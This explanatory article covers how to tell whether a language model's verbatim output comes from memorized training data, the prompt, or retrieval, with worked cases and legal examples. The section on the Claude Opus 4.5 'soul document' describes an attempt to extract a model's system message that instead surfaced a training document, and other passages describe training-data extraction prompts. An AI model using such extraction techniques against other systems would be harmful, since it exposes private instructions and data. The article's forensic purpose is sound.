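# Confounds in attributing a language model's reproduced text to training memorization

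## Where reproduced text can come from

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers that a developer adjusts by training the model on a very large collection of documents. Sometimes the output matches an existing document word for word, and readers often take the match as proof that the model memorized that document. Privacy complaints and a good deal of litigation rest on this inference. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright, a growing number of them over what the models output. The inference can fail because other causes, called confounds, can produce the same match.

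An invented case shows how many there are. An employee of a letting agency asks the agency's chatbot to write to a tenant about a boiler repair. The draft contains 60 consecutive words identical to a private email that a colleague, Ruth, sent to another tenant two years earlier. Ruth concludes that somebody trained the model on her mail. She may be right, but an investigator has six explanations to separate:

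- The employee had pasted an old email thread into the conversation, with Ruth's message quoted at the bottom, and the model copied it.
- The chatbot searched the agency's mail archive, or the web, and placed Ruth's message in front of the model before it answered. This is retrieval.
- Letting agents write this kind of message in nearly the same words every week, and the model predicted the passage without ever having had it.
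- The tenant who received the email posted it in full on a housing forum, and the model learned it from there.
- Ruth had adapted a template, and the training data held another agent's version with a different name and date.
- The training data held Ruth's email itself.

More than one of these can be true at once. For example, the email might be both in the training data and at the bottom of the pasted thread.

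### How a model produces a passage

A model processes and generates text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Its context is everything it processes while answering, including the system's instructions, the conversation, any pasted text, stored notes and the results of tools such as search. The model uses this context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks one token, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the process. Lemley and Cooper illustrate this loop with Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has released. They gave it the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and took the most probable token at each step. Within a few steps, the model was producing the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* verbatim.

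Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it gives the same output for the same prompt, apart from small hardware effects. In practice, systems often draw the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so one prompt can produce different outputs on different runs.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. For three tokens y₁, y₂ and y₃ and a context c:

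P(y₁ y₂ y₃ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × P(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂)

Suppose Ruth's email includes the words "please leave the spare key with", and the draft has reached "please leave the". If the model gives "spare" a probability of 0.4, then "key" 0.9, then "with" 0.5, the probability of all three is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18. In a hundred runs of the prompt, they would appear about eighteen times, and there would be no reason to suspect anything.

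The product of the per-token probabilities shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. Ruth's 60 words are about 81 tokens, at the usual conversion of 50 tokens to roughly 37 words. At a typical probability of 0.5 per token, the whole passage has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ and would effectively never appear. At 0.99 per token, it would appear in about 44% of runs. So when 60 exact words do appear, something has probably pushed the per-token probabilities very high, but this calculation doesn't identify the cause.

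### Why the output does not show its source

If the model had memorized Ruth's email, it might give each of the three words in "spare key with" a probability of 0.99, for a product of 0.97. It might give the same probabilities if it had never been trained on the email but the employee had pasted it into the conversation and asked it to reuse the wording. The weights and the context both affect the output through the same next-token probabilities, so a reader can't tell from the words alone which one they came from.

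A model can reproduce text by copying it from the prompt, whether or not it trained on that text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show this with a deliberately silly experiment in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They took 3,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the public training corpus of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a chat model, and another 3,000 from entries that appeared after the training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data. They put each passage in a prompt and told the model to repeat it. The model exactly reproduced 70.1% of the passages from its training data and 70.6% of those it could not have trained on, a difference well within sampling error. Someone who tested only the training passages could have reported a 70% success rate at extracting training data, even though the experiment measured only copying from the prompt.

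Finding the text in the context does not rule out that the weights hold it too. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) studied what models do when the prompt contradicts what they learned in training. One example asks which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on. The answer is Antarctica, but a sentence planted in the prompt puts it in the Americas. For their tests they kept only questions where a model could produce either answer, depending on the prompt. When the planted sentence read like an authoritative record, the models copied it and almost never gave the true answer. The researchers then altered the models' internal activations to reduce the copying. On one set of questions, Gemma2-2B, a small model, returned to the true answer 66% of the time, which shows that its weights had held the knowledge even when it copied from the prompt. The study tested short factual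 answers from small models, not 60-word passages, so it is only a caution for Ruth's case.

For longer passages, the natural test is to hold the text fixed and vary the surrounding context. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) does this by scoring the same continuation of the same opening with nothing else in the context, with a related document added, and with an irrelevant one added. A score from only one of these conditions mixes the contributions of the weights and the context.

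### Memorization, extraction, completion and membership

A model has memorized a text when its weights encode that specific text, so that the model gives it a higher probability than predictability alone explains. Extraction means getting the model to output text that it memorized. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Memorization therefore happens during training. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, stress this against the view that a user's prompt creates the copy, and they treat the output as a symptom of memorization. They use "extraction" only when the user is trying to get the text, and "regurgitation" when a model reproduces training text regardless of the user's intent. The letting agent was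 not looking for Ruth's email, so if the model had memorized it, the draft would be regurgitation.

Nobody can read a memorized passage directly off a model's weights, so researchers mostly look for memorization in its outputs. In the standard completion test, they give the model the start of a known text and check whether it produces the rest. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, mostly use 50-token sequences, prompting the model with the first 25 tokens and checking whether greedy decoding produces the other 25. They count a completion as extraction only if someone has also verified that the text was in the training data, for instance by searching it.

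A text that was in the training data is a member, and a text that was not is a non-member. This sounds like a plain yes or no, but it depends on what counts as the same text. Liu and colleagues call a sequence a member if it shares at least one n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, with anything in the training data, and the answer changes with n. Cooper and colleagues instead set a tolerance and count a text as a member if the data holds anything within that distance of it. With a tolerance of zero, another agent's version of Ruth's template leaves her email a non-member. With a looser one the email becomes a member, though nobody ever touched her mailbox. (Researchers still dispute which definition is right.)

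Cooper reports that the field usually requires at least 50 tokens for an extraction claim, because common phrases produce too many accidental matches below that length. Ruth's passage is well over 50 tokens, but the minimum guards only against coincidence. Cooper separately warns about prompts that leak the text they are supposed to elicit.

### What a failed completion test means

If the investigator gives the chatbot the first half of Ruth's email and gets back something quite different, it would be a mistake to end the investigation there, as two novels show.

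Lemley and Cooper prompted Llama 3.1 70B with a short snippet from the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book and got back a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. They then tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which they know from a court case was in Llama's training data. They used prompts of several lengths, but the model always produced hard-boiled prose that wasn't close to Kadrey's text. The sample they print does name the book's hero, whom the prompt had not mentioned. An investigator who relied on the completion test would have wrongly concluded that the book was absent from the training data.

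One reason is that models do not memorize most of what they train on. Another is that a model can memorize a passage and still almost never produce it. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later novel by the same author to set a threshold above which predictability could not explain a passage's probability. Passages covering 68.5% of the book exceeded the threshold, but passages covering only 12.3% would be likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts each. The remaining passages above the threshold are still too improbable for any practical amount of prompting to produce.

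Cooper notes that models trained to behave like chatbots tend not to emit training data under the standard procedures. Lemley and Cooper point out that a deployed product may also filter outputs, so a user may never see text that the underlying model has memorized. A failed test on the agency's chatbot is therefore evidence about that product, with that prompt and those settings, but very weak evidence about whether Ruth's email was in the training data.

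### Four claims

"The model memorized my email" bundles together several claims, and they need different evidence. In order of rising strength they are:

| Claim | Explanations it rules out | Checks that bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The text came from the weights. | Copying from the context; retrieval | Checking whether the text was already in the prompt; checking for web search, caches and other live sources |
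| 2. The text was too improbable for the model to have predicted it. | Prediction without exposure | Running the same test on similar texts that the model cannot have trained on |
| 3. The text or a close variant was in the training data. | Chance resemblance to some different text | Near-duplicates, fragments and paraphrases |
| 4. The model learned the text from this particular source. | Another copy; a near-duplicate | Text that appears on many websites; identifying which copy the model learned from |

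Cooper and colleagues describe a similar sequence in which researchers first measure the probability of a text, then show that predictability cannot explain it, then conclude that the text is a memorized member of the training data, and only then claim extraction. Ruth's complaint needs an earlier step to rule out the agency chatbot's context as the source, because nobody controlled what was in it. It also needs a final step to show that the text came from her mailbox, as she alleges, and not from a forum.

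A verbatim match alone does not establish any of the four claims. The repetition experiment shows this for claim 1, since a model that has just read a passage reproduces it about equally well whether or not it trained on it.

Claim 2 is harder to dismiss. Cooper calls a sufficiently long match "overwhelming evidence" of memorization, and that seems right for a page of *Harry Potter*, provided the prompt did not supply the page. Long matches are strong evidence because they are usually improbable without memorization, but formulaic text can be predictable even at length. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe a passage listing the names of liver enzymes and their abbreviations, which Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, continued word for word. The continuation, about a dozen words, occurs exactly once in Pythia's training data. An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before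 training had reached the passage, produced the same words, so the model could continue the passage without having seen it. The same may be true of licences and other boilerplate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched for 50-token training passages that the model OLMo-2-1B could complete, and licence texts were especially common among them. To find out how much of Ruth's email is boilerplate, the investigator can check whether the model completes other agents' recent letters, which it cannot have trained on, equally well.

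The Pythia case also shows that an investigator cannot skip to claim 3. The passage was in the training data, so a corpus search would have found it, but an investigator who relied on that result would have explained the output incorrectly.

A match also doesn't show that the training data contained that exact text. Liu and colleagues trained models, collected sequences that the models could complete, deleted every exact occurrence from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences, because near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments remained in the data and some sequences, such as ones that count upward, were easy to predict. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. Cooper and colleagues object that near-duplicates should count as members of the training data, so these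 completions don't discredit extraction as evidence. This is a good objection to the broad conclusion that they do, and it is why claim 3 has to include close variants, but it doesn't help Ruth with claim 4.

For that, she would need to know what the model would have done without her mailbox. Researchers call this kind of comparison counterfactual memorization. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition from earlier work as the average accuracy on a text of models trained on it, minus the average accuracy of models trained without it. For Ruth's source, researchers would compare models trained with and without her mailbox, leaving the forum post in the data for both. If the forum post was enough to teach the model the passage, the difference would be close to zero even though her email was in the data. The comparison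 requires training models again, and Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* that doing this for every text would take too much computation to be practical, so researchers train a few models that each leave out a whole batch of texts. Ruth and her investigator will instead have the chatbot's draft, perhaps the agency's logs, and any other copies of the email they can find.

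## Checking whether the text was already in the prompt

The first step is to check the agency's logs, because a copy of Ruth's email in the chatbot's context would be enough to explain the draft. Language models are very good at copying, and nearly all of them contain attention heads, which give each earlier token a weight and carry information forward from the tokens with the largest weights. Some of these are "retrieval heads" that copy directly from the context, as Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Suppose the draft has reached "please leave the spare", and an old email in the context has the same four words followed by "key". A head that puts most of its weight on that spot can make the model almost certain to write "key" next, and this can repeat for each word to the end of the email.

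### Text the user cannot see

The employee who asked for the letter saw a chat window, which shows only part of the context. Ruth's email could have been in several other places:

- System instructions. The agency or its software supplier writes these, and employees normally never see them. They may include a few sample letters for the chatbot to imitate.
- Earlier turns. The employee may have pasted the thread an hour before and forgotten it.
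- Uploaded files. A tenancy file can have years of correspondence at the back.
- Stored notes. Some chatbots save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, so wording pasted in March can turn up in a letter in June.

Search results enter the context too, and they need separate checks because they can change from day to day.

Software may add text to a prompt even after a user has tried to turn off all such additions. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes experiments in which the researchers put each question to Claude Opus 5.5 in a new session, started in an empty folder with a random name. They disabled tools, memory and project files, and cut the system prompt to one sentence. Claude Code, the program they used to reach the model, still added the working folder, the date, the session budget and the account's email address.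 None of this was relevant to their questions. In Ruth's case, an email address at the agency's domain might be relevant, because it contains the name of the firm whose letters are in dispute.

The model's own writing is also part of the context. If the passage appeared in an earlier draft, or in the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering, the final answer may repeat it from there. The investigator then has to find where the passage first appeared and explain why the model produced it there.

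### Prompts that produce a match by themselves

When Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat passages from the prompt, it did equally well on training and non-training text, so its success was not evidence of memorization. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had noted this problem in 2021, in the first study to extract training data from a large language model. They counted a string as extractable if some prefix made it the model's most likely continuation, but acknowledged in a footnote that a request to repeat a sentence would make any string qualify. They found no simple fix, because someone could also ask for the sentence in lower case, so they prompted the model only with short prefixes.

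Asking a model to repeat a text doesn't show that it memorized the text, and a more sophisticated test can fail in much the same way. Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model has memorized a text if some prompt shorter than the text can elicit it. A program searches for such a prompt, and the score is the length of the text divided by the length of the prompt, both in tokens. A score above 1 counts as memorization. The test is appealing because a 14-token prompt seems too short to contain a 17-token sentence.

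Cooper and colleagues ran this search on Meta's Llama 2 13B with a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky: "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." The search found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token line, a score of 1.21. They also ran it on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training cutoff. It found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token remark, a score of 1.05. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but the search's success alone does not show that it did, because the search also succeeded on a remark the model cannot have memorized.

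A weakness of the demonstration is that it did not use quite the published test. In 11 of their 16 runs, Cooper and colleagues found that the released code accepted prompts that failed to produce the target when the model generated text. They therefore counted a prompt as successful if the geometric mean probability of the target's tokens was at least 0.9. For Brunson's 23-token sentence, that guarantees only about a 9% chance that the model produces the whole sentence each time it generates text.

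The Brunson prompt also contained several of his own words, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario", while the Gretzky prompt contained none of Gretzky's. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for each target word it reuses, though they have not validated this measure. With a penalty of one token per word, two reused words would lower Brunson's score to 23/24, below the threshold, while Gretzky's would stay at 1.21.

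A more general safeguard is to run the same search on the same model with comparable text from after the training cutoff. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested random strings and later news articles, and their search never found a prompt shorter than the text. However, they ran these checks on the Pythia models, while their main results came from other models. Neither kind of text much resembles a famous quotation.

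### When the prompt supplies part of the passage

In most real cases, the prompt contains some of the text but not all of it. The ordinary completion test, for example, deliberately gives the model the opening. It is still a fair test as long as the investigator scores only the words that the prompt did not supply.

Cooper and colleagues split a passage into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, put the prefix in the prompt, and compute the probability of the suffix given the prefix. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can do this through teacher forcing, which means feeding in the real text and reading off the probability of the real next token at each position, without generating any text.

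Suppose the employee had typed the first 25 words of Ruth's email as a suggested opening, and the draft repeated them and carried on for the other 35. The prompt then supplied roughly the first 34 of the passage's 81 tokens. The probability that matters is the product over the other 47:

P(y₃₅ … y₈₁ | c, y₁ … y₃₄) = P(y₃₅ | c, y₁ … y₃₄) × … × P(y₈₁ | c, y₁ … y₈₀)

Here c is the rest of the context. The investigator should report a match of 35 words, which is just short of the 50-token minimum that researchers usually require. Calling it a 60-word match would count the words the employee typed as evidence that the model memorized the text.

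Words from a text that are scattered through the prompt are harder to discount than a quoted opening. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Xinyue Liu and colleagues prompted models with detailed plot summaries of book excerpts and counted every run of five or more words that matched the book. Because a summary can leak wording, they removed any five-word run that also occurred in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues object that a summary supplies characters, events and distinctive phrases, which a model could reassemble into five-word matches that the prompt never contained intact. Cooper and colleagues don't show how often this happened, but Liu's study had no comparison with books outside the training data, so it is unknown how much of its result is leakage.

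The same thing could easily happen at the agency. Imagine that the employee had typed: "Tell Mrs Okafor the engineer is coming on Thursday between 8 and 12, and she should leave the spare key with number 14." That request supplies nearly everything unusual in the letter, and the wording that remains is what most letting agents would write anyway. To find out how much the request contributed, the investigator could write an equally detailed one for a letter that a colleague finished last week, too recently for any training run. If the model matches that letter about as closely, the match with Ruth's is no evidence of memorization. (Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a formal test with a known false-positive rate.)

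### Removing the passage

When the investigator can get the records, the procedure is simple enough:

1. Obtain the full context as the model received it, with system instructions, files, notes and tool results. A transcript of the chat is not enough.
2. Search it for the output. Look for runs of five or six words as well as the whole passage, and ignore capitals, punctuation and line breaks, because email programs rearrange quoted text. Check scanned files by eye or with text recognition, since an ordinary search won't find words in an image.
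3. Remove every copy of the passage. Email threads often quote the same message several times, and one remaining copy is enough to reproduce it. Put an unrelated email of similar length in its place so that the request still makes sense.
4. Run the request many times in clean sessions, both with the passage and without it.

The runs with the passage still in the prompt are needed because the original draft is a single draw, which doesn't show how often that context produces the passage. If a passage has probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Three clean runs without a match are therefore very weak evidence, since a passage that comes up 5% of the time needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of appearing, and one that comes up 1% of the time needs 299.

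*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines influence as this test does. Information influences an answer if the model gives the answer it points to and would not give that answer without it. If Ruth's passage appears regularly when the old email is in the context and never when it is removed, the email's presence there is the best explanation of the draft, and her complaint loses its main evidence. The weights might still hold her email in a form that this request does not bring out.

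If the passage keeps appearing after the removal, the investigator has ruled out the pasted copy as the source. Concluding that the text came from the weights (claim 1) also requires a complete record of the context, because an unlogged note or search result containing the passage would produce the same outcome.

Asking the chatbot where it got the wording can't replace these checks. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes several ways a model might answer such a question. It might use information left over from producing the answer, reread the document, or check whether the answer fits its existing knowledge. With Ruth's email in the context, rereading would find the passage there whether or not the first draft had used it.

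### Automated ablation

Removing passages by hand is slow when the context is long and nobody knows which part to suspect, so researchers have automated the process, which they call context attribution. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) divides the context into parts, usually sentences, and removes random subsets of them. For each subset, it computes the probability that the language model would give its original response. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability (on a log-odds scale) from which sentences were present, and uses each sentence's coefficient as its attribution score. The method can work with few removals because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

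Random subsets help with repeated emails. Suppose a thread contains Ruth's message twice, and either copy is enough for the model to reproduce it. Removing one copy at a time changes nothing, so both would score zero. A random subset leaves out both copies about a quarter of the time, and the probability of the passage drops sharply in those trials, so both copies get positive scores.

Later methods mostly reduce the computation required. AT2 (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses removals on a set of training examples to learn which attention heads to rely on. It can then score new responses from the attention weights alone. It was about as accurate as methods that repeat the removals for every response, and several times more efficient. *TracLLM* (2025) adapts the approach to long contexts by searching for the influential passages instead of testing every one.

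The methods work poorly when the context and the weights hold the same text, which is the case that matters most here. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four of them, including ContextCite and TracLLM, in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They compared how each method ranked the parts of a context for a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on additional text. On Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical. Because the fine-tuned model can answer without a supporting passage, that passage can score near zero, just as an irrelevant one does. The researchers also adapted the methods to label each passage as known from the weights or only from the context, but the scores could not separate the two.

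A low score would still be useful to Ruth's investigator. If the context contains her email word for word, and removing it hardly changes the probability of the passage, the low score is unlikely to mean that the email was irrelevant. The model could produce the passage some other way, and the investigator would next need to find out how. However, Trinh and colleagues tested knowledge needed to answer questions, so their figures may not apply to long verbatim passages.

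Other researchers examine the model's internal activations. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can identify from these activations whether a completion came from context or memory. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared nine models' activations with and without a document in the context, to test whether the difference showed that the document had been in the training data. Their measure ranked a training document above a non-training one 71% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. The training documents in that test were older than the others, so some of the signal may reflect the age of the text, and performance fell sharply on another benchmark. Yu and colleagues say that the method does not certify the source of any single output. It also requires access to the model's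 internals, which the agency almost certainly lacks for a commercial chatbot.

### The Claude Opus 4.5 document

In late 2025, Richard Weiss faced the question of whether a text came from a model's context or its weights. He was trying to recover the system message of Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 when the model produced a section called "soul_overview". Weiss was used to Claude models inventing sections of their system messages, so he regenerated the response ten times. The only difference was one dropped parenthetical. He eventually recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens describing the model's character and values. Willison (2025) quotes his account in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*.

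The similarity of the ten outputs is good evidence against invention, because a model making up a long text would be unlikely to make up the same one ten times. It is much weaker evidence about whether the text was in the context or memorized from training, because a hidden instruction and a well-memorized document would both come out nearly the same each time. The ten outputs were also regenerations within one conversation, so they shared whatever that conversation contained.

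The text's length was better evidence, because a 14,000-token document could not have been part of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new constitution* that a later text of just over 35,000 tokens was more than ten times as long as that prompt, which was therefore roughly 3,500 tokens at most. The document could still have come from an unpublished instruction. Weiss concluded that it was "compressed" into the model's weights, as The Decoder reported in *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*.

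Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, settled the matter when she wrote that the text was based on a real document and that "we did train Claude on it", including in supervised learning, where a model trains on example text. She added that the recovered versions were not always completely accurate, though most were "pretty faithful". WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms 'Soul Document' Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) nonetheless described the model as reproducing its training data verbatim, a stronger claim than Askell made.

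Askell's statement confirms that the document was in training, but it doesn't explain how the model learned the wording so well. In January 2026 Anthropic published a full version as Claude's constitution, and *Claude's new constitution* describes it as a crucial part of the company's training process. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company also uses the constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. If Anthropic used the earlier document in the same way, Opus 4.5 may have trained on many passages that quoted or restated it. Outsiders also cannot check Weiss's text word for word against the published constitution, because Askell had said that the document was still changing, and the January version is about two and a half times as long as the one he recovered.

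## Checking for web search, caches and other live sources

The agency's logs may show that nobody pasted Ruth's email into the conversation and that no file or instruction contained it, but the chatbot could still have fetched it. Many chatbots search the web or a company's own records while they answer. Whatever they find goes into the context, where the model can copy it as easily as it could copy pasted text.

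### From query to answer

Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and some court filings call it grounding. CNN describes it in four steps in its complaint against Perplexity, a company that sells an AI "answer engine", *Cable News Network, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The product receives a prompt, finds related content, combines the two, and passes the result to a language model, which writes the answer. With more of the detail filled in, the letter to the tenant might have come about like this:

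1. The employee asks for a letter about a boiler repair.
2. The model, or the software around it, turns the request into a search query such as "letter to tenant boiler repair access".
3. A search engine compares the query with its index, a database of pages that it collected earlier. The forum post containing Ruth's email is the third result.
4. The software takes the text of the top results, either from copies stored in the index or by fetching the live pages. It cuts long pages into passages and keeps the most relevant ones.
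5. It adds those passages to the context.
6. The model writes the letter with Ruth's email in front of it.

The employee sees only the first step and the last.

Step 4 causes the most trouble later, because a stored copy can remain after the original page is gone. Perplexity has said its index covers "hundreds of billions of webpages". CNN quotes a 2023 interview in which Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, said the company collected pages at least every few hours. Similarly, a search of the agency's own mail archive might return a message that Ruth deleted from her mailbox last year.

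Products also differ in how closely the model sticks to the text it retrieves. Srinivas has described Perplexity's principle as "you're not supposed to say anything that you don't retrieve". Other chatbots mix retrieved text with what the model learned in training, so an answer that used a search may still contain sentences that did not come from the search results.

### Why citations are unreliable

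The presence or absence of links in an answer doesn't reliably show whether the text came from a search or from the model's weights. Some products attach links to pages they fetched, even if the model didn't use them. Others let the model write the links, and a model with no search tool can write a plausible web address because its training data contained many.

Retrieval can also leave no link. The chatbot may have reused a page it fetched for an earlier question, or searched a private archive with no public address to cite. When there is a link, it sometimes points to a site that copied the article instead of to the original. The investigator should open every cited page and look for the passage, but treat the result as evidence that needs further checking.

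### Tool-call logs

A language model relies on a surrounding program to open web pages. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, and the program runs the search and returns the results. The best log records the query, the page addresses, the returned text, and the time. If Ruth's 60 words appear in the returned text, that text explains the draft as well as a pasted email would.

Many logs hold less than this. A log that has the page addresses but not the text proves that a search happened, but the pages may have changed since then. Some products run a search before the model receives the request, so there is no tool call to record. If the chatbot's supplier runs the searches on its own servers, the agency may have only the question and the answer.

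An empty search log is good evidence that no search took place only if the system would have recorded one. The investigator can check this by asking the chatbot about something in that morning's news and seeing whether an entry appears.

### The date test

A model cannot have memorized a text that did not exist when its training ended. If a passage first appeared after the cutoff, the investigator can rule out memorization without access to the system, which makes this the easiest check. An earlier date does not show whether the passage was memorized or retrieved, because the text may or may not have been in the training data and a search engine can return old pages as easily as new ones.

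Ruth's email is two years old, so for most current models she learns nothing from the test. It could still help with the forum copy. If the tenant posted the email last month, the model can't have learned it from the post, but the chatbot could have found the post in a search.

Both dates are harder to establish than they look. Developers usually state a cutoff for the main training run, but later fine-tuning can add newer text. Developers also update models without renaming them. In its January 2025 release notes, OpenAI announced that it had moved the cutoff of GPT-4o, then its main chat model, from November 2023 to June 2024. The investigator needs the cutoff of the version that produced the text, with a margin of some months.

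The date on a web page can also be misleading, because the text may be older than the page. A news report published in September may quote a speech from 2019 or reprint a press release from July. The relevant date is that of the oldest copy of the passage anyone can find.

### Rerunning the request without search

The next check is to switch search off and repeat the original request many times in new sessions. If the passage keeps appearing, retrieval is not needed to explain it, provided the switch disconnected every live source.

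Switching off a setting labelled "web search" may leave the mail archive, stored notes or a cache of earlier results connected. One way to test for this is to put a page online containing an invented phrase, wait until the chatbot can find the page with search on, then switch search off and ask again. If the chatbot still produces the phrase, it is still connected to some outside source.

A rerun without search is harder to interpret if the passage disappears. Retrieval may have been the source, or the model may write a different kind of letter when it has no search results. As with a pasted email, a few runs without the passage are weak evidence.

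The investigator also needs runs with search on for comparison. These runs can quickly become impossible because pages disappear, search rankings change and companies block each other's crawlers. If the passage appears in neither set of runs, the test has failed to reproduce the event and can't show where the text came from.

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. GEMA had expressly excluded the online search function, as the Delhi High Court recounts in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026). Simple prompts still produced the exact lyrics, and the Munich Regional Court found that the models had memorized them.

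A stricter version of the same check replaces the chat product with an application programming interface (API), which most developers sell and which lets a customer send text directly to the model. With no tools attached, the context should contain little beyond what the investigator sends. But the API may serve a different version of the model, without the product's instructions, so the model behind the chatbot may have memorized the passage even if the API model fails to reproduce it.

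An API may use retrieval too. PPC Land's *CNN sues Perplexity for copying 17,000 works in landmark AI copyright case*, a trade-press report, describes CNN's claim that Perplexity's Search API reproduced large parts of several articles when given their titles. Because that API is built to search, verbatim text from it isn't evidence that a model memorized anything. If a product uses a model whose weights are public, the cleanest option is to run the model on a computer with no internet connection.

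### The publisher's server logs

A website's server normally records the time of each page request, the visitor's network address and the name reported by the visitor's software. If the housing forum's log shows that the chatbot company's software requested the thread two seconds before the draft appeared, retrieval is very likely. This check requires the forum's cooperation but not the chatbot company's.

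The absence of a visit from a publisher's server log is much weaker evidence than a recorded visit. According to CNN, Perplexity answers from a stored index as well as from live pages, and it may obtain CNN's articles through third parties. If an answer came from the index or a third party, CNN's log would show no visit at the time of the answer. An assistant built into a web browser can be even harder to detect because it may read a page that the user's browser has already loaded, which the server records as an ordinary reader's visit.

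A visit can also mislead, because companies send crawlers both to build search indexes and to collect training data. A request made a month before the draft could have served either purpose. Software can also give a false name, so the investigator should compare the network address with those the company publishes for its crawlers.

### ANI v. OpenAI

The date test settled an important question in an Indian lawsuit against OpenAI. Asian News International (ANI), one of India's largest news agencies, sued in November 2024, alleging that OpenAI had copied its reports to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduced them. ANI asked for an interim injunction to restrain OpenAI until the trial. Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused the request on 24 July 2026.

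ANI had offered nine illustrations of copying, which it attributed to memorization. Neither side disputed that training had ended in April 2022 for GPT-4 and in April 2024 for GPT-4o. The judge listed eight of ANI's articles, all published later, between 9 August and 30 September 2024. He concluded that training on these articles could not have produced the responses.

The April 2024 date conflicts with OpenAI's release notes, which list a November 2023 cutoff for GPT-4o before its update. This doesn't matter here because even the updated model's June 2024 cutoff is earlier than the first article.

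In another example, ANI asked ChatGPT for the latest news from its website. ChatGPT listed four stories, including one about a stock market rally after American inflation data for August. A model that stopped training in April could not have had this information without retrieving it.

The judge cautiously inferred that the responses came from retrieval, calling them "in the nature of live links, perhaps reflecting RAG technique". The dates alone rule out memorization of the articles, but concluding that the text was retrieved also requires ruling out the prompt and prediction. This is easy for the example that ANI argued in most detail, an interview with the mother of Neeraj Chopra, who had just won silver in the javelin at the 2024 Olympics. She spoke in Hindi, and ANI translated her words into English. ChatGPT's answer contained part of the translated quotation, and a model is unlikely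 to produce a particular translator's wording by chance.

The prompts did not supply that wording either. ANI first asked what Chopra's mother had told the media about the Pakistani gold medallist, then asked ChatGPT to "try to tell me exactly what she said". The judge called the second prompt adversarial, meaning that ANI designed it to extract a copy. That may matter legally, but it does not undermine the inference about the source, because the prompt contains none of her answer. If anything, asking for her exact words could make a chatbot with a search tool more likely to look up the quotation.

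The elimination is less certain for some of the other articles. One reports a politician's account of the 1999 hijacking of an Indian airliner, and he could have given that account in similar words years earlier. The judge did not examine most of these illustrations, because ANI did not argue them at the hearing.

It is also less clear where ChatGPT found the text. The judge named ANI's website as the source, but ANI sells its reports to newspapers that publish them on their own sites, as its lawyers emphasized. ChatGPT could have found the interview on any of those sites, and ANI's server logs would then not have recorded the visit.

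The judge also found that the responses were not substantially similar to ANI's articles. The Chopra answer shared only part of a quotation with a much longer report, and ChatGPT had added its own commentary, so the match was weak regardless of its source.

The ruling is provisional, and the judge wrote that it would have no bearing on the final outcome. He left several matters for the main proceedings:

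- Whether OpenAI's models memorize and regurgitate ANI's work. He called these disputed questions that need evidence at trial.
- Whether retrieved output can infringe copyright at all. ANI had not pleaded this. He did find, provisionally, that the particular responses before him did not infringe.
- Who owns the individual articles, if OpenAI challenges ANI's ownership.

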